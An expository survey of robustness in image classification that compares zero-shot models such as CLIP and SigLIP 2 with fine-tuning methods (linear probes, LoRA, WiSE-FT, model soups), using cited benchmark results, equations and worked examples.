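Augmentation and generated images both add to a task's own training set. Supporters of zero-shot models leave that set out, train a model on web images of every kind, and then use it for the task directly. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP and argued that this should make a classifier more robust. Some patterns a network learns from ImageNet hold only within ImageNet, such as which animals appear on which backgrounds, or how annotators chose between two similar labels. A model that never trained on ImageNet can't have learned these patterns there, so it doesn't lose accuracy when they disappear.

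Corrected labels give some evidence that such regularities exist. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the test images of 625 ImageNet classes, allowing several labels per image. They compared models including EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and SigLIP 2, a zero-shot successor to CLIP that Google released in 2025. EVA-02 scored 90.1% with the old labels and 90.0% with the new ones, while SigLIP 2 rose from 84.1% to 87.1%. On 1,894 images that show a single class and whose original label was wrong, SigLIP 2 scored 33.9% and EVA-02 26.8%. EVA-02 is more accurate overall, but it seems to have learned some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes.

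Radford and colleagues concede in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit regularities that web images and test images share. For example, cows often stand on pasture in web photographs too, so a model trained on them could still rely on the grass to recognize a cow.

### The older meaning of zero-shot

Before CLIP, a zero-shot model usually meant one that recognises classes missing from its training images, with the help of a list of attributes for each class. A network that has never seen a zebra might still recognise one as "striped, hoofed, four-legged" if it has learned stripes from tigers and hooves from horses. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2022), in *How Robust are Discriminatively Trained Zero-Shot Learning Models?*, tested a standard model of this kind, which scores how well image x fits class y by

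F(x, y) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(y).

Here θ(x) is the image's feature vector, φ(y) is the class's list of attributes, and the matrix W links features to attributes. Training adjusts W on the familiar classes. For a new image, the model picks the unfamiliar class with the highest score.

Yucel and colleagues applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to three datasets of bird species, scenes and animals. On clean images, the model recognised 54.5% to 62.0% of images from classes absent from its training. Noise removed up to 60% of that accuracy on the birds and scenes. Retraining with AugMix raised clean accuracy by one percentage point on scenes but lowered it by three on birds and seven on animals. They conclude that existing robustness methods make no tangible difference to such models, and suspect that the models are too weak to begin with. When the animal model could also choose classes from its training,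 its clean accuracy was 78.8% on those classes and 15.3% on the unfamiliar ones.

The fragility of attribute-based models is weak evidence about CLIP. Those models train on the target dataset with some classes left out. CLIP does not train on that dataset, but it has probably seen most of the classes, since many web captions mention things like goldfish.

### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with captions by searching for 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. They first trained a network to predict each caption word by word, which was slow. Predicting the words regardless of order was three times as efficient, and merely picking the right caption for an image was another four times as efficient. CLIP uses this last task. Each training step works as follows:

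1. The software draws a batch of N image–caption pairs, with N = 32,768.
2. An image encoder turns image i into a vector uᵢ, and a text encoder turns caption j into a vector vⱼ. Both vectors have length 1, so uᵢ·vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them and measures their similarity.
3. The software computes all N × N similarities and adjusts both encoders to lower the loss.

The loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ) + ln( exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·vᵢ/τ) ) ].

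The first logarithm is the usual classification loss, with the N captions as the classes for image i. The second is the same loss with the N images as the classes for caption i. Both terms fall as matching pairs become more similar and all other pairs become less similar. The temperature τ, also a learned parameter, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. A model that gave every caption the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4.

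To classify an image, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a lighthouse". The text encoder turns the prompt for class k into a vector tₖ, and the probability of class y is

p(y|x) = exp(u·t_y/τ) / Σₖ exp(u·tₖ/τ).

Suppose a photograph has similarities of 0.28 with the prompt for "lighthouse", 0.24 with "parachute" and 0.21 with "goldfish". With τ = 0.01, the lowest value that CLIP's training allows, dividing by τ gives 28, 24 and 21. The exponentials of these numbers are in the ratio 1 : 0.018 : 0.001, so the probabilities are 98.1%, 1.8% and 0.1%. An embroidered lighthouse might have similarities of 0.25, 0.23 and 0.22, which give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. CLIP is less confident but still correct, because "lighthouse" remains the closest prompt.

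CLIP computes the prompt vectors once per task and uses them as the weights of a linear classifier. Changing the task requires new prompts but no further training.

### CLIP's results under shift

In 2021, CLIP was exceptionally robust to natural shifts. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) lists the large version of CLIP at 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 69.0% on the new photographs of ImageNetV2, a drop of 6.5 points. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNet-trained classifiers predicts 1.11 × 75.5 − 20.2 = 63.6% on ImageNetV2, a drop of about 12 points. CLIP's effective robustness on this shift, the amount by which it beat that prediction, was about 5.4 points. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar drop of 5.9 points for a smaller version.

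Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with ImageNet-trained models on seven natural shifts, including drawings, video frames and the unusual viewpoints of ObjectNet. A ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these images as on ImageNet's test set. Zero-shot CLIP models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75%. Fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features with ImageNet's training images raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy on the shifted images, which is broadly consistent with Radford and colleagues' argument.

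Leaving out the target task may not be necessary, though. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), Feuer, Joshi and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on 2.4 million images from ImageNet and three other sources. On 100 ImageNet classes, it was about as robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images, so the variety of the images may matter more than the captions.

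CLIP did much worse on damaged pictures than on natural shifts. Huang and colleagues found that the smaller version's accuracy fell from 66.7% on ImageNet to an average of 57.2% on four natural shifts, but to 25.5% on ImageNet-C. The everyday edits that Liu and colleagues tested lowered CLIP's performance far less, probably because they were milder.

### The successors of 2025

SigLIP 2 replaces CLIP's loss with one that classifies every pairing of an image and a caption in the batch as a match or not. Tschannen and colleagues trained it on 10 billion images with captions in 109 languages. They also trained it to write captions and to predict the features of hidden patches. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, kept CLIP's loss but changed much of the rest of the training recipe, and finished by training on 22 million videos and generated captions. The table gives zero-shot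 accuracy in per cent. It includes BASIC, a Google model from *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021), to show the accuracy that a very large private dataset made possible soon after CLIP.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | ObjectNet | A | R | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size (2021) | 66.7 | 60.9 | 55.3 | 47.9 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| SigLIP 2, base size | 78.2 | 71.4 | 73.6 | 55.0 | 91.7 | 68.9 |
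| Perception Encoder, base size | 78.4 | 71.7 | 71.9 | 62.4 | 88.7 | 66.1 |
| BASIC (2021) | 85.7 | 80.6 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 95.7 | 76.1 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 |
| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 |

At the same size, both successors are far more accurate than CLIP on every test. Among the largest models, the 2025 ones did no better than BASIC on ImageNet or ImageNetV2, but scored about six points higher on ObjectNet and five to seven points higher on ImageNet-A. Perception Encoder's 92.6% on ImageNet-A is slightly above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people.

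Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 has hardly changed. The same line, extrapolated slightly, predicts 74.6% for the largest Perception Encoder, which scores 5.6 points above that prediction, compared with 5.4 for CLIP. Progress on ObjectNet is clearer. CLIP's large version scored 69.9% there, nearly six points below its ImageNet accuracy, while the largest 2025 models score about three points above theirs. Models can score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet because the two share only 113 classes, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. The same applies to ImageNet-R, which has 200 classes.

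A dataset left out of training can still influence a model's design. Bolya and colleagues tracked all six test sets while they tuned their recipe, so some of their choices may suit these tests in particular.

*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) looked at geographical differences instead. Most CLIP-type models discard images whose captions aren't in English, which removes many photographs taken outside English-speaking countries. When the researchers kept the other languages without increasing the amount of training, accuracy at recognising landmarks rose from 52.8% to 65.8%. Accuracy stayed at 37.2% on Dollar Street, a set of household objects from rich and poor homes around the world. ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.4% to 79.5% because the model saw fewer English captions. More training raised it to 81.3%, but a smaller model lost accuracy on ImageNet even with the extra training.

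General multimodal models, which answer questions about images in words, can also classify zero-shot, but early results were poor. *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* (2025) cites 60.6% accuracy on ImageNet for OpenAI's GPT-4V, against 74.8% for a large CLIP model. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) found that such models were not close to the best specialist models on any task, including classification.

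Kisel and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how the models were tested. They gave each model all 1,000 class names and replaced any answer outside the list with the nearest name on it. They also corrected ImageNet's labels. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 76.4% with the old labels and 82.4% with the new ones, still below SigLIP 2's 87.1%. Multiple-choice tests with four options overstate the accuracy of multimodal models like GPT-4o because they leave out most of the confusable classes. Kisel and colleagues used only ordinary ImageNet photographs, and current multimodal models are several generations newer, so these scores are a poor guide to how today's models would handle sketches or odd viewpoints.

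### Choosing what to train on

A zero-shot model's makers can't adjust the data to the task, but they can choose which web images to use. These choices are hard to compare when laboratories also use different networks and training lengths. *Building the Next Generation of Multimodal Models* (Ilharco, 2024) describes DataComp, a 2023 benchmark that fixes the training code and computing budget. Participants supply only the training set, whereas researchers usually compete on methods with a fixed dataset. In one track, they select from CommonPool, which contains 12.8 billion image–caption pairs from the web. In the other, they may use any source that doesn't overlap with the tests.

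Participants can choose among four scales, which take between 4 and 40,000 GPU hours per training run. Filters ranked largely the same at every scale, so a small team can test ideas with little compute. One simple filter keeps an image-caption pair only if an existing CLIP model scores the two as similar enough. Others look for keywords in the caption or compare image features.

The fixed budget makes filtering a trade-off between quality and variety. With a budget of 12.8 billion pairs, a model trains on each pair in the unfiltered CommonPool once. If a filter keeps a quarter of the pool, the model trains on each remaining pair four times. The repetition was worthwhile in the original experiments, where the best filter raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 6.9 points over the unfiltered pool.

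MetaCLIP, the predecessor of MetaCLIP 2, balances the data by matching captions against a list of 500,000 concepts and limiting how often common ones appear, without using a trained model as a filter. If a concept has n matches and the threshold is t, MetaCLIP keeps each matching image-caption pair with probability t/n, or 1 if n is below t. With a threshold of 20,000, it keeps 1% of the pairs for a concept with two million matches and all of the pairs for a rare beetle with 300.

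We can use results from Tschannen and colleagues to compare three data selection methods. The models have the same large architecture and image size, but they did not receive the same amount of training. DFN filters data with a trained network.

| Selection | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 75.5 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| MetaCLIP | 79.2 | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| DFN | 82.2 | 75.7 | 74.8 |

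DFN used a filter fine-tuned on ImageNet. It scored three points higher than MetaCLIP on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, whose photographs are very similar to ImageNet's, but almost no higher on ObjectNet. The next larger architecture shows the same pattern, with no gain on ObjectNet. With a smaller architecture, however, DFN gained between three and four points on each of the three tests. Tuning a filter to the target dataset may bring back some of the dependence on that dataset that zero-shot training was meant to avoid.

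Besides data selection, changes to the training recipe can improve robustness. Bolya and colleagues tested such changes while keeping the 2.3 billion pairs and the amount of computation fixed. Finishing training at a higher image resolution added 0.5 points on ImageNet but 1.4 on the average of the six test sets. Augmentation helped even with billions of images, as heavier cropping, colour changes and mirror images added 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

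### Specialised images

Critics point out that many tasks use images that rarely appear on the web with useful captions. Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 linear probe trained on each task's labels. CLIP did better on 16 of 27 datasets, but it was weak on satellite images, lymph-node tumours, German traffic signs and counting objects. It trailed the probe by more than ten points on aircraft models and flower species.

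A test without examples may be unfair for a task such as finding tumours, which almost nobody could do without instruction. Later zero-shot models also do much better than earlier ones on some tasks. At identifying aircraft models, the largest Perception Encoder scored 78.2% and SigLIP 2 scored 73.6%, while the base version of the original SigLIP scored 44.0%. Accuracy on satellite images has improved much less. On a set of 45 kinds of land use and buildings, BASIC scored 72.7% and the largest Perception Encoder scored 75.8%. The difference may arise because people who post photographs of aircraft often name the model, while few captions describe land use from above.

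A few labelled images per class can be enough to outperform a zero-shot model. Radford and colleagues estimated how many labelled images per class a linear probe on CLIP's features would need to match zero-shot CLIP. The median across datasets was 5.4, but the estimates ranged from less than one to 184. A team with a dozen labelled slides per class may therefore do better with a probe, at least on images from the same hospital.

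### Dependence on prompts

Zero-shot accuracy also depends on how the user words the prompts. A bare class name can be ambiguous, since ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine. It also differs from most web captions, which are longer than one word. Writing "A photo of a" before the class name raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 different prompts added another 3.5 points.

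Tailored prompts may make robustness tests unfair. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses "This is a sketch of a" for ImageNet-Sketch and "This is an artistic rendering of" for ImageNet-R. Such prompts give the model information about the shift that an ordinary classifier doesn't get. Radford and colleagues found that using each dataset's own class names raised average effective robustness by five points, mostly because a few datasets have classes that don't match ImageNet's. Supporters can fairly call this flexibility an advantage, since a user who knows that the images are sketches can say so in the prompt. If the shift is unexpected, however, a score obtained with tailored prompts is too optimistic.

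Test-time prompt tuning also adjusts the prompt to each test image. It makes many augmented copies of the image, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and changes the prompt's vectors to make the average prediction more certain. Huang and colleagues found that this raised the smaller CLIP's average accuracy on four natural shifts from 57.2% to 59.9%, but left it at about 25.5% on ImageNet-C. A method that combines the predictions for the confident copies by vote, without changing the prompt, reached 60.9% on the natural shifts, so the extra views of the image seem to help more than the changes to the prompt.

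### Familiar backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the footnote's point about shared regularities in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), using a dataset called CounterAnimal. They sorted photographs of each animal by background, then paired a background on which a CLIP model did well with one on which it did much worse. For polar bears, the backgrounds were snow and grass. CLIP models with other architectures and training data also lost accuracy on the harder backgrounds, but ImageNet-trained models were affected much less.

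CounterAnimal exaggerates the weaknesses of zero-shot models relative to ImageNet-trained ones, because Wang, Lin and colleagues chose its backgrounds based on a CLIP model's failures. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, because it consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. CounterAnimal is still good evidence that zero-shot models have spurious features of their own, which tests built around ImageNet's weaknesses can miss.

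Supporters can reply that these features depend on the training data and the model's size, both of which can improve. Wang, Lin and colleagues found that larger models and higher-quality training data reduced the loss of accuracy on unusual backgrounds.

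## The case for transfer learning: pretraining, then fine-tuning without losing robustness

A hospital that wants to classify tissue slides may have only a few thousand labelled images, too few to teach a network from scratch how shapes and textures vary with lighting, camera and angle. With transfer learning, the hospital can start from a network that learned this from millions of other images, and use its own labels to connect the network's features to its classes. If the pretraining images vary in ways that the hospital's images don't, the features may also work better on new slides that differ from the labelled ones.

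Fine-tuning on labels from the target task improves accuracy over zero-shot use. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started with a large CLIP model that scored 76.6% on ImageNet without training on it. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels raised this to 86.2%. On the satellite and camera-trap images of WILDS, zero-shot CLIP scored below 30%, so labels are nearly essential for such tasks.

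### Training the last layer, all layers or a small add-on

A linear probe trains only the final layer, which takes little compute because the software can extract each image's features once and reuse them. Full fine-tuning also updates every weight in the encoder.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the encoder's behaviour while training only a small number of weights. The best-known method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix M and learns a correction to it:

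M′ = M + BA,

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a matrix of 2,304 × 768 weights and r = 8, A and B together hold 24,576 numbers, against 1.77 million in M. BitFit, a still smaller method, trains only the constants that each layer adds to its output. These methods save memory, and on small datasets they also lower the risk of damaging features that took large-scale pretraining to learn.

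Researchers disagree about when parameter-efficient methods outperform full fine-tuning. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) contrasts two earlier benchmarks. On a set of skin-lesion images, Dutt and colleagues found that LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning once they removed about a fifth of the training data, while BitFit was best only when less than a fifth remained. Teuber and colleagues found differences between datasets that the amount of data could not explain.

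### Higher accuracy, less effective robustness

Radford and colleagues noticed that fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features raised ImageNet accuracy but not accuracy under distribution shift. Wortsman and colleagues later repeated the comparison and added full fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
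| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Linear probe | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |

Full fine-tuning gained almost ten points on ImageNet and lost twelve on ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2 accuracy rose, but effective robustness still disappeared. To see this, take the baseline that Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted to standard ImageNet models. With logit(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)), it is

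logit(β) = 0.9225 · logit(acc₁) − 0.4896.

For the zero-shot model, β is 64.7%, so its effective robustness ρ is 70.5 − 64.7 = 5.8 points. For the fully fine-tuned model, β is 76.9% and ρ is −0.1 points, so an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would have done just as well on the new photographs.

Andreassen and colleagues tracked the decline by testing models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Google had pretrained the networks on ImageNet, on a larger version with about 21,000 classes, or on JFT, an internal collection of 300 million images. Effective robustness rose, peaked partway through fine-tuning and then fell, while accuracy on both the ordinary and the shifted images was still increasing. Larger networks and larger pretraining sets gave higher peaks, and networks that started from random weights never had a comparable one. By the end of fine-tuning, effective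 robustness was gone on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

A pretrained model at its peak seems to get different images wrong than standard models do. In ImageNet's test set, 4.8% of the images were misclassified by every standard model, but the best pretrained model got a tenth of these right. Andreassen and colleagues looked through the 237 images it got right and saw no pattern.

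They then tried to preserve the robustness and failed. One attempt mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning data, in case the network was forgetting what it had learned. Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally cut its accuracy on ImageNet, its pretraining task, from 69% to 39%. With the mixture, it kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet but was no more robust on a new CIFAR-10 test set. Keeping the original output classes or changing the order of easy and hard examples didn't help either.

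The loss of robustness is also hard to notice. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten passes at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. A team that picks its settings by ordinary accuracy could easily choose the less robust model.

### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, attribute the loss of robustness to the way the encoder and the final layer change together. A very small model shows the effect. Suppose each image has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The encoder computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the final layer multiplies it by v. Pretraining has produced b₁ = b₂ = 1, so v = 2 would give the correct output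 for every image. But in the target training images, x₂ is always 0.

A linear probe starts from v = 0 and changes only v. Fitting the training images requires v·b₁ = 2, so v ends at 2. The model is then 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is also correct for images where x₂ isn't 0.

Full fine-tuning changes b₁ as well. It can't change b₂, because the gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂. When the training steps are very small, v and b₁ grow together in such a way that v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1. Training stops when v·b₁ = 2, at b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25, and the model is

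2x₁ + 1.25x₂.

The model fits every training image perfectly, but for a shifted image with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it outputs 1.25 instead of 2. The encoder has learned to scale x₁ up too much, and the final layer has adjusted to that, which leaves too little weight on x₂. Stopping early doesn't help, because v climbs from 0 to 1.25 and never gets near 2.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect and the shifted images vary in directions that the training images don't, fine-tuning from a random final layer has some error on the shifted images throughout training, while a linear probe has none. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on ordinary images because it can correct the features.

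The remedy is to fit a linear probe first, then fine-tune the whole network from there. In the toy model, v then starts at 2, where the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In a real network the features do change, but 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten shifts, using encoders pretrained with CLIP's method or on images alone. The averages in the table are percentages.

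| | Ordinary images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The gap was largest for a network trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, which scored 79.7% with a probe and 55.5% after full fine-tuning. The two exceptions were ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which closely resemble the original test sets. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point by accuracy on the shifted images, fine-tuning scored lower than the probe, at 61.3% against 67.1%.

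The direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small next to an accuracy gap of several points.

A linear probe isn't always the safer choice. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of fine-tuning on six image styles and tested each model on other styles. Linear probes had the lowest robustness, 61%, and full fine-tuning the highest, 73%. This may still fit the theory, because probing works well only if the pretrained features already suit the task. Kumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could beat the probe when they used a weaker encoder.

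### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tune in the ordinary way and then go part of the way back. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the fine-tuned model with the corresponding weight of the zero-shot model:

θ = (1 − α) θ_zero-shot + α θ_fine-tuned.

The blend is the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. It is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either model.

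When only the final layer has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. Suppose that for an embroidered lighthouse the zero-shot model gives "lighthouse" a score of 5 and "parachute" 2, while the fine-tuned model gives them 3 and 4. At α = 0.5 the averages are 4 and 3, so the blended model correctly picks "lighthouse". It helps that each model tends to have a wider gap between its top two scores on the images it handles well. Wortsman and colleagues found that this gap was larger for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and for the zero-shot model under shift.

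That explanation doesn't carry over directly to full fine-tuning, because a deep network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points usually produces a network that does no better than chance. Averaging apparently works here because fine-tuning starts at the zero-shot weights and stays in a region where accuracy remains high all along the line between the two models. It is still not known why the region has this property.

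With α = 0.5, the blend of the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned CLIP models reached 86.8% on ImageNet and averaged 76.9% on the five shifts. It beat both component models on both measures, and its average under shift was 8.3 points above that of full fine-tuning. Choosing the best α using the test results would have added only another 0.5 points, so α = 0.5 is a sensible default. On ImageNetV2, the blend scored 79.5%, nine points above the zero-shot model. By the baseline above, its effective robustness there is about 1.8 points, compared with 5.8 for the zero-shot model. WiSE-FT therefore gives the highest accuracy but doesn't preserve all of the zero-shot model's effective robustness.

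The method also worked where zero-shot CLIP was poor. It scored 3.5 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted satellite images and 6.2 points higher on images from new camera traps, and was never more than 0.3 points lower on ordinary images. It needs a zero-shot classifier to start from, which an encoder trained on images alone doesn't have. For such encoders, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) fits a linear probe, fine-tunes from it and averages the weights of the two models.

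Model soups, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead average the weights of several fine-tuned models. The models share a pretrained starting point but differ in learning rate, augmentation or random seed. A "greedy" soup adds them one at a time, best first, and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out images doesn't fall. Teams usually train many versions while looking for good settings, so a soup often needs no extra training. The method builds on an earlier finding by Neyshabur and colleagues that error stays low along the straight line between the weights of two fine-tuned copies of one model. But a greedy soup selects models by ordinary accuracy, which the learning-rate experiment showed can be a poor guide to robustness.

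Another approach changes the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning drops CLIP's text encoder and trains a classifier. In 2022, Goyal and colleagues proposed keeping CLIP's own loss, turning each label into a caption such as "a photo of a lighthouse", and continuing to match images with captions. The hope is that the features change less if the objective stays the same. Keeping the loss probably isn't enough by itself. Wortsman and colleagues took a BASIC model fine-tuned this way on half of ImageNet and averaged it with the zero-shot version. Accuracy under shift rose by more than 7 points and ImageNet accuracy by 0.4, so fine-tuning with the pretraining loss had still reduced robustness considerably.

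### Fine-tuned models on damaged images

All of these experiments used natural shifts. Corruptions raise a somewhat different problem, because noise and blur disturb the fine detail that a network's first layers pick up.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* that a network's early layers are most robust early in training. In networks trained from scratch, these layers' features for clean and corrupted images grew less alike as training went on. Freezing the layers early raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting them to an earlier state partway through training, then training them very slowly, gave 43.1%.

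The improvement is clear, but its cause is less certain. Yang and colleagues froze the early layers after anywhere from 0 to 40 passes, and robustness declined slightly the later they froze them. Freezing at 0 would leave these layers at their random starting values. If that works as well as freezing later, the benefit comes from keeping the layers from adapting to fine detail, and they may not need to learn anything robust first. The method can also reduce clean accuracy, which fell from 76.4% to 74.3% with AutoAugment. The main experiments involve no pretraining, so they don't show that fine-tuning loses robustness in the same way.

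Two medical studies from 2026 compared fine-tuning methods directly and reached opposite conclusions about LoRA. *MoPET* (Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues, July 2026) adapted three encoders to twelve sets of medical images, including X-rays, ultrasound and tissue. It trained them on clean images, then gave each test image one random corruption at a random strength. The table shows clean accuracy in per cent, with the drop under corruption in brackets. AdaptFormer is another parameter-efficient method, which adds small trainable modules to the network.

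| | CLIP | DINO | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 82.8 (−7.7) | 84.8 (−7.1) | 86.5 (−4.5) |
| LoRA | 88.0 (−6.2) | 88.1 (−6.1) | 89.0 (−5.0) |
| AdaptFormer | 82.8 (−14.8) | 82.1 (−19.9) | 79.8 (−29.9) |

When images were corrupted, LoRA lost less accuracy than full fine-tuning with CLIP and DINO, and slightly more with DINOv3, a 2025 encoder trained on images alone. LoRA was still more accurate on corrupted images with all three encoders because its accuracy on clean images was higher. AdaptFormer also trains few weights but performed very poorly, so training few weights does not guarantee robustness.

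Cui, Huang and colleagues found in *MedFM-Robust* (May 2026) that LoRA was the least robust of the methods they tried. They tested segmentation (outlining an organ or lesion). Their score was the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area the two cover. Corruption lowered this score by an average of 0.048 with LoRA and 0.025 with full fine-tuning. Most of the gap came from one of the two models they tested. On the other model, common corruptions lowered the score by 0.025 with LoRA and 0.021 with full fine-tuning.

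The difference in task could explain the disagreement, but so could the training settings. Cui and colleagues describe a single learning rate of 0.0001 for fine-tuning, while Doerrich and colleagues raised theirs to 0.001 for LoRA and the other small methods. On clean endoscopy images, the model with the large gap scored only 0.628 with LoRA, against 0.826 with full fine-tuning, so LoRA may have been undertrained. Neither study supports a general rule that one method is more robust.

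John and Behmanush's *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (November 2026) adds little. They fine-tuned three networks pretrained on ImageNet on four sets of small images, then tested them with random noise and adversarial examples. The ranking of the networks changed from one dataset to the next. But they didn't include a network trained from scratch or a zero-shot model for comparison, so we can't tell from the results what pretraining or fine-tuning contributed. Some of the numbers also look wrong, because DenseNet's scores for random noise and for one of the attacks are identical to two decimals on two datasets.

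If a team knows what damage to expect, it can fine-tune on images with that damage. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) add a training step before fine-tuning. They make two copies of a pretrained encoder, freeze one and feed it clean images. They train the other to reproduce the frozen copy's features from the same images with heavy noise, heavy blur or up to 90% of the pixels blacked out. They then fine-tune this second copy with labels. In most settings, this gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning directly on damaged images with the same number of labels. The method requires clean versions of the training images and a separate encoder for each kind of damage.

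### Pretraining doesn't remove bias from the target data

None of these remedies helps if the target dataset itself is biased. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, separate two reasons why a model fails under distribution shift. It may have to extrapolate to images unlike any in its training set, such as night scenes after training on daylight. Or it may have learned a bias, such as "cats are indoors", from otherwise familiar images. They argue that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias.

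They prove this for logistic regression, a linear classifier with a single layer of weights. If the training images vary only in some directions, gradient descent ends at

w = w_data + P w_start,

where w_data depends only on the training set, and P keeps the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all the training images. In the two-coordinate example, the training images fix the weight on x₁, whatever the model knew before. The weight on x₂ stays where pretraining left it.

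To test the idea on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. Two of the alterations require no extrapolation. In one, a colour tint predicts the class in training but not in testing, and in the other, the classes change in frequency. The other two alterations introduce random tints or upside-down pictures only at test time. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models in three ways each and compared them with the same architecture trained from scratch. Effective robustness was substantial when the test images had new tints or were upside down, but close to zero for the two shifts that require no extrapolation.

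Cohen-Wang and colleagues found much the same with natural shifts. Among 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 1.8 points, even though one model was pretrained on two billion captioned images. On ImageNet-Sketch, some models were far above the baseline. They then trained a classifier to pick out the sketches that could pass for ImageNet pictures. Pretraining helped much less on those sketches than on the rest.

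This also helps explain what Andreassen and colleagues saw. As fine-tuning converges, the target data override pretraining wherever they are informative, so the advantage on ImageNetV2 disappears. Part of the advantage survives on the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R, where ImageNet is less informative. The zero-shot model's 5.8 points on ImageNetV2 don't contradict the rule, because that model had not learned ImageNet's biases.

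In practice, a team needs both pretraining and a separate remedy for bias. On FMoW's satellite images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined a pretrained CLIP network with retraining the final layer on equal numbers of images from each region. The two steps corrected mostly different mistakes, and the combination was more robust than either alone.

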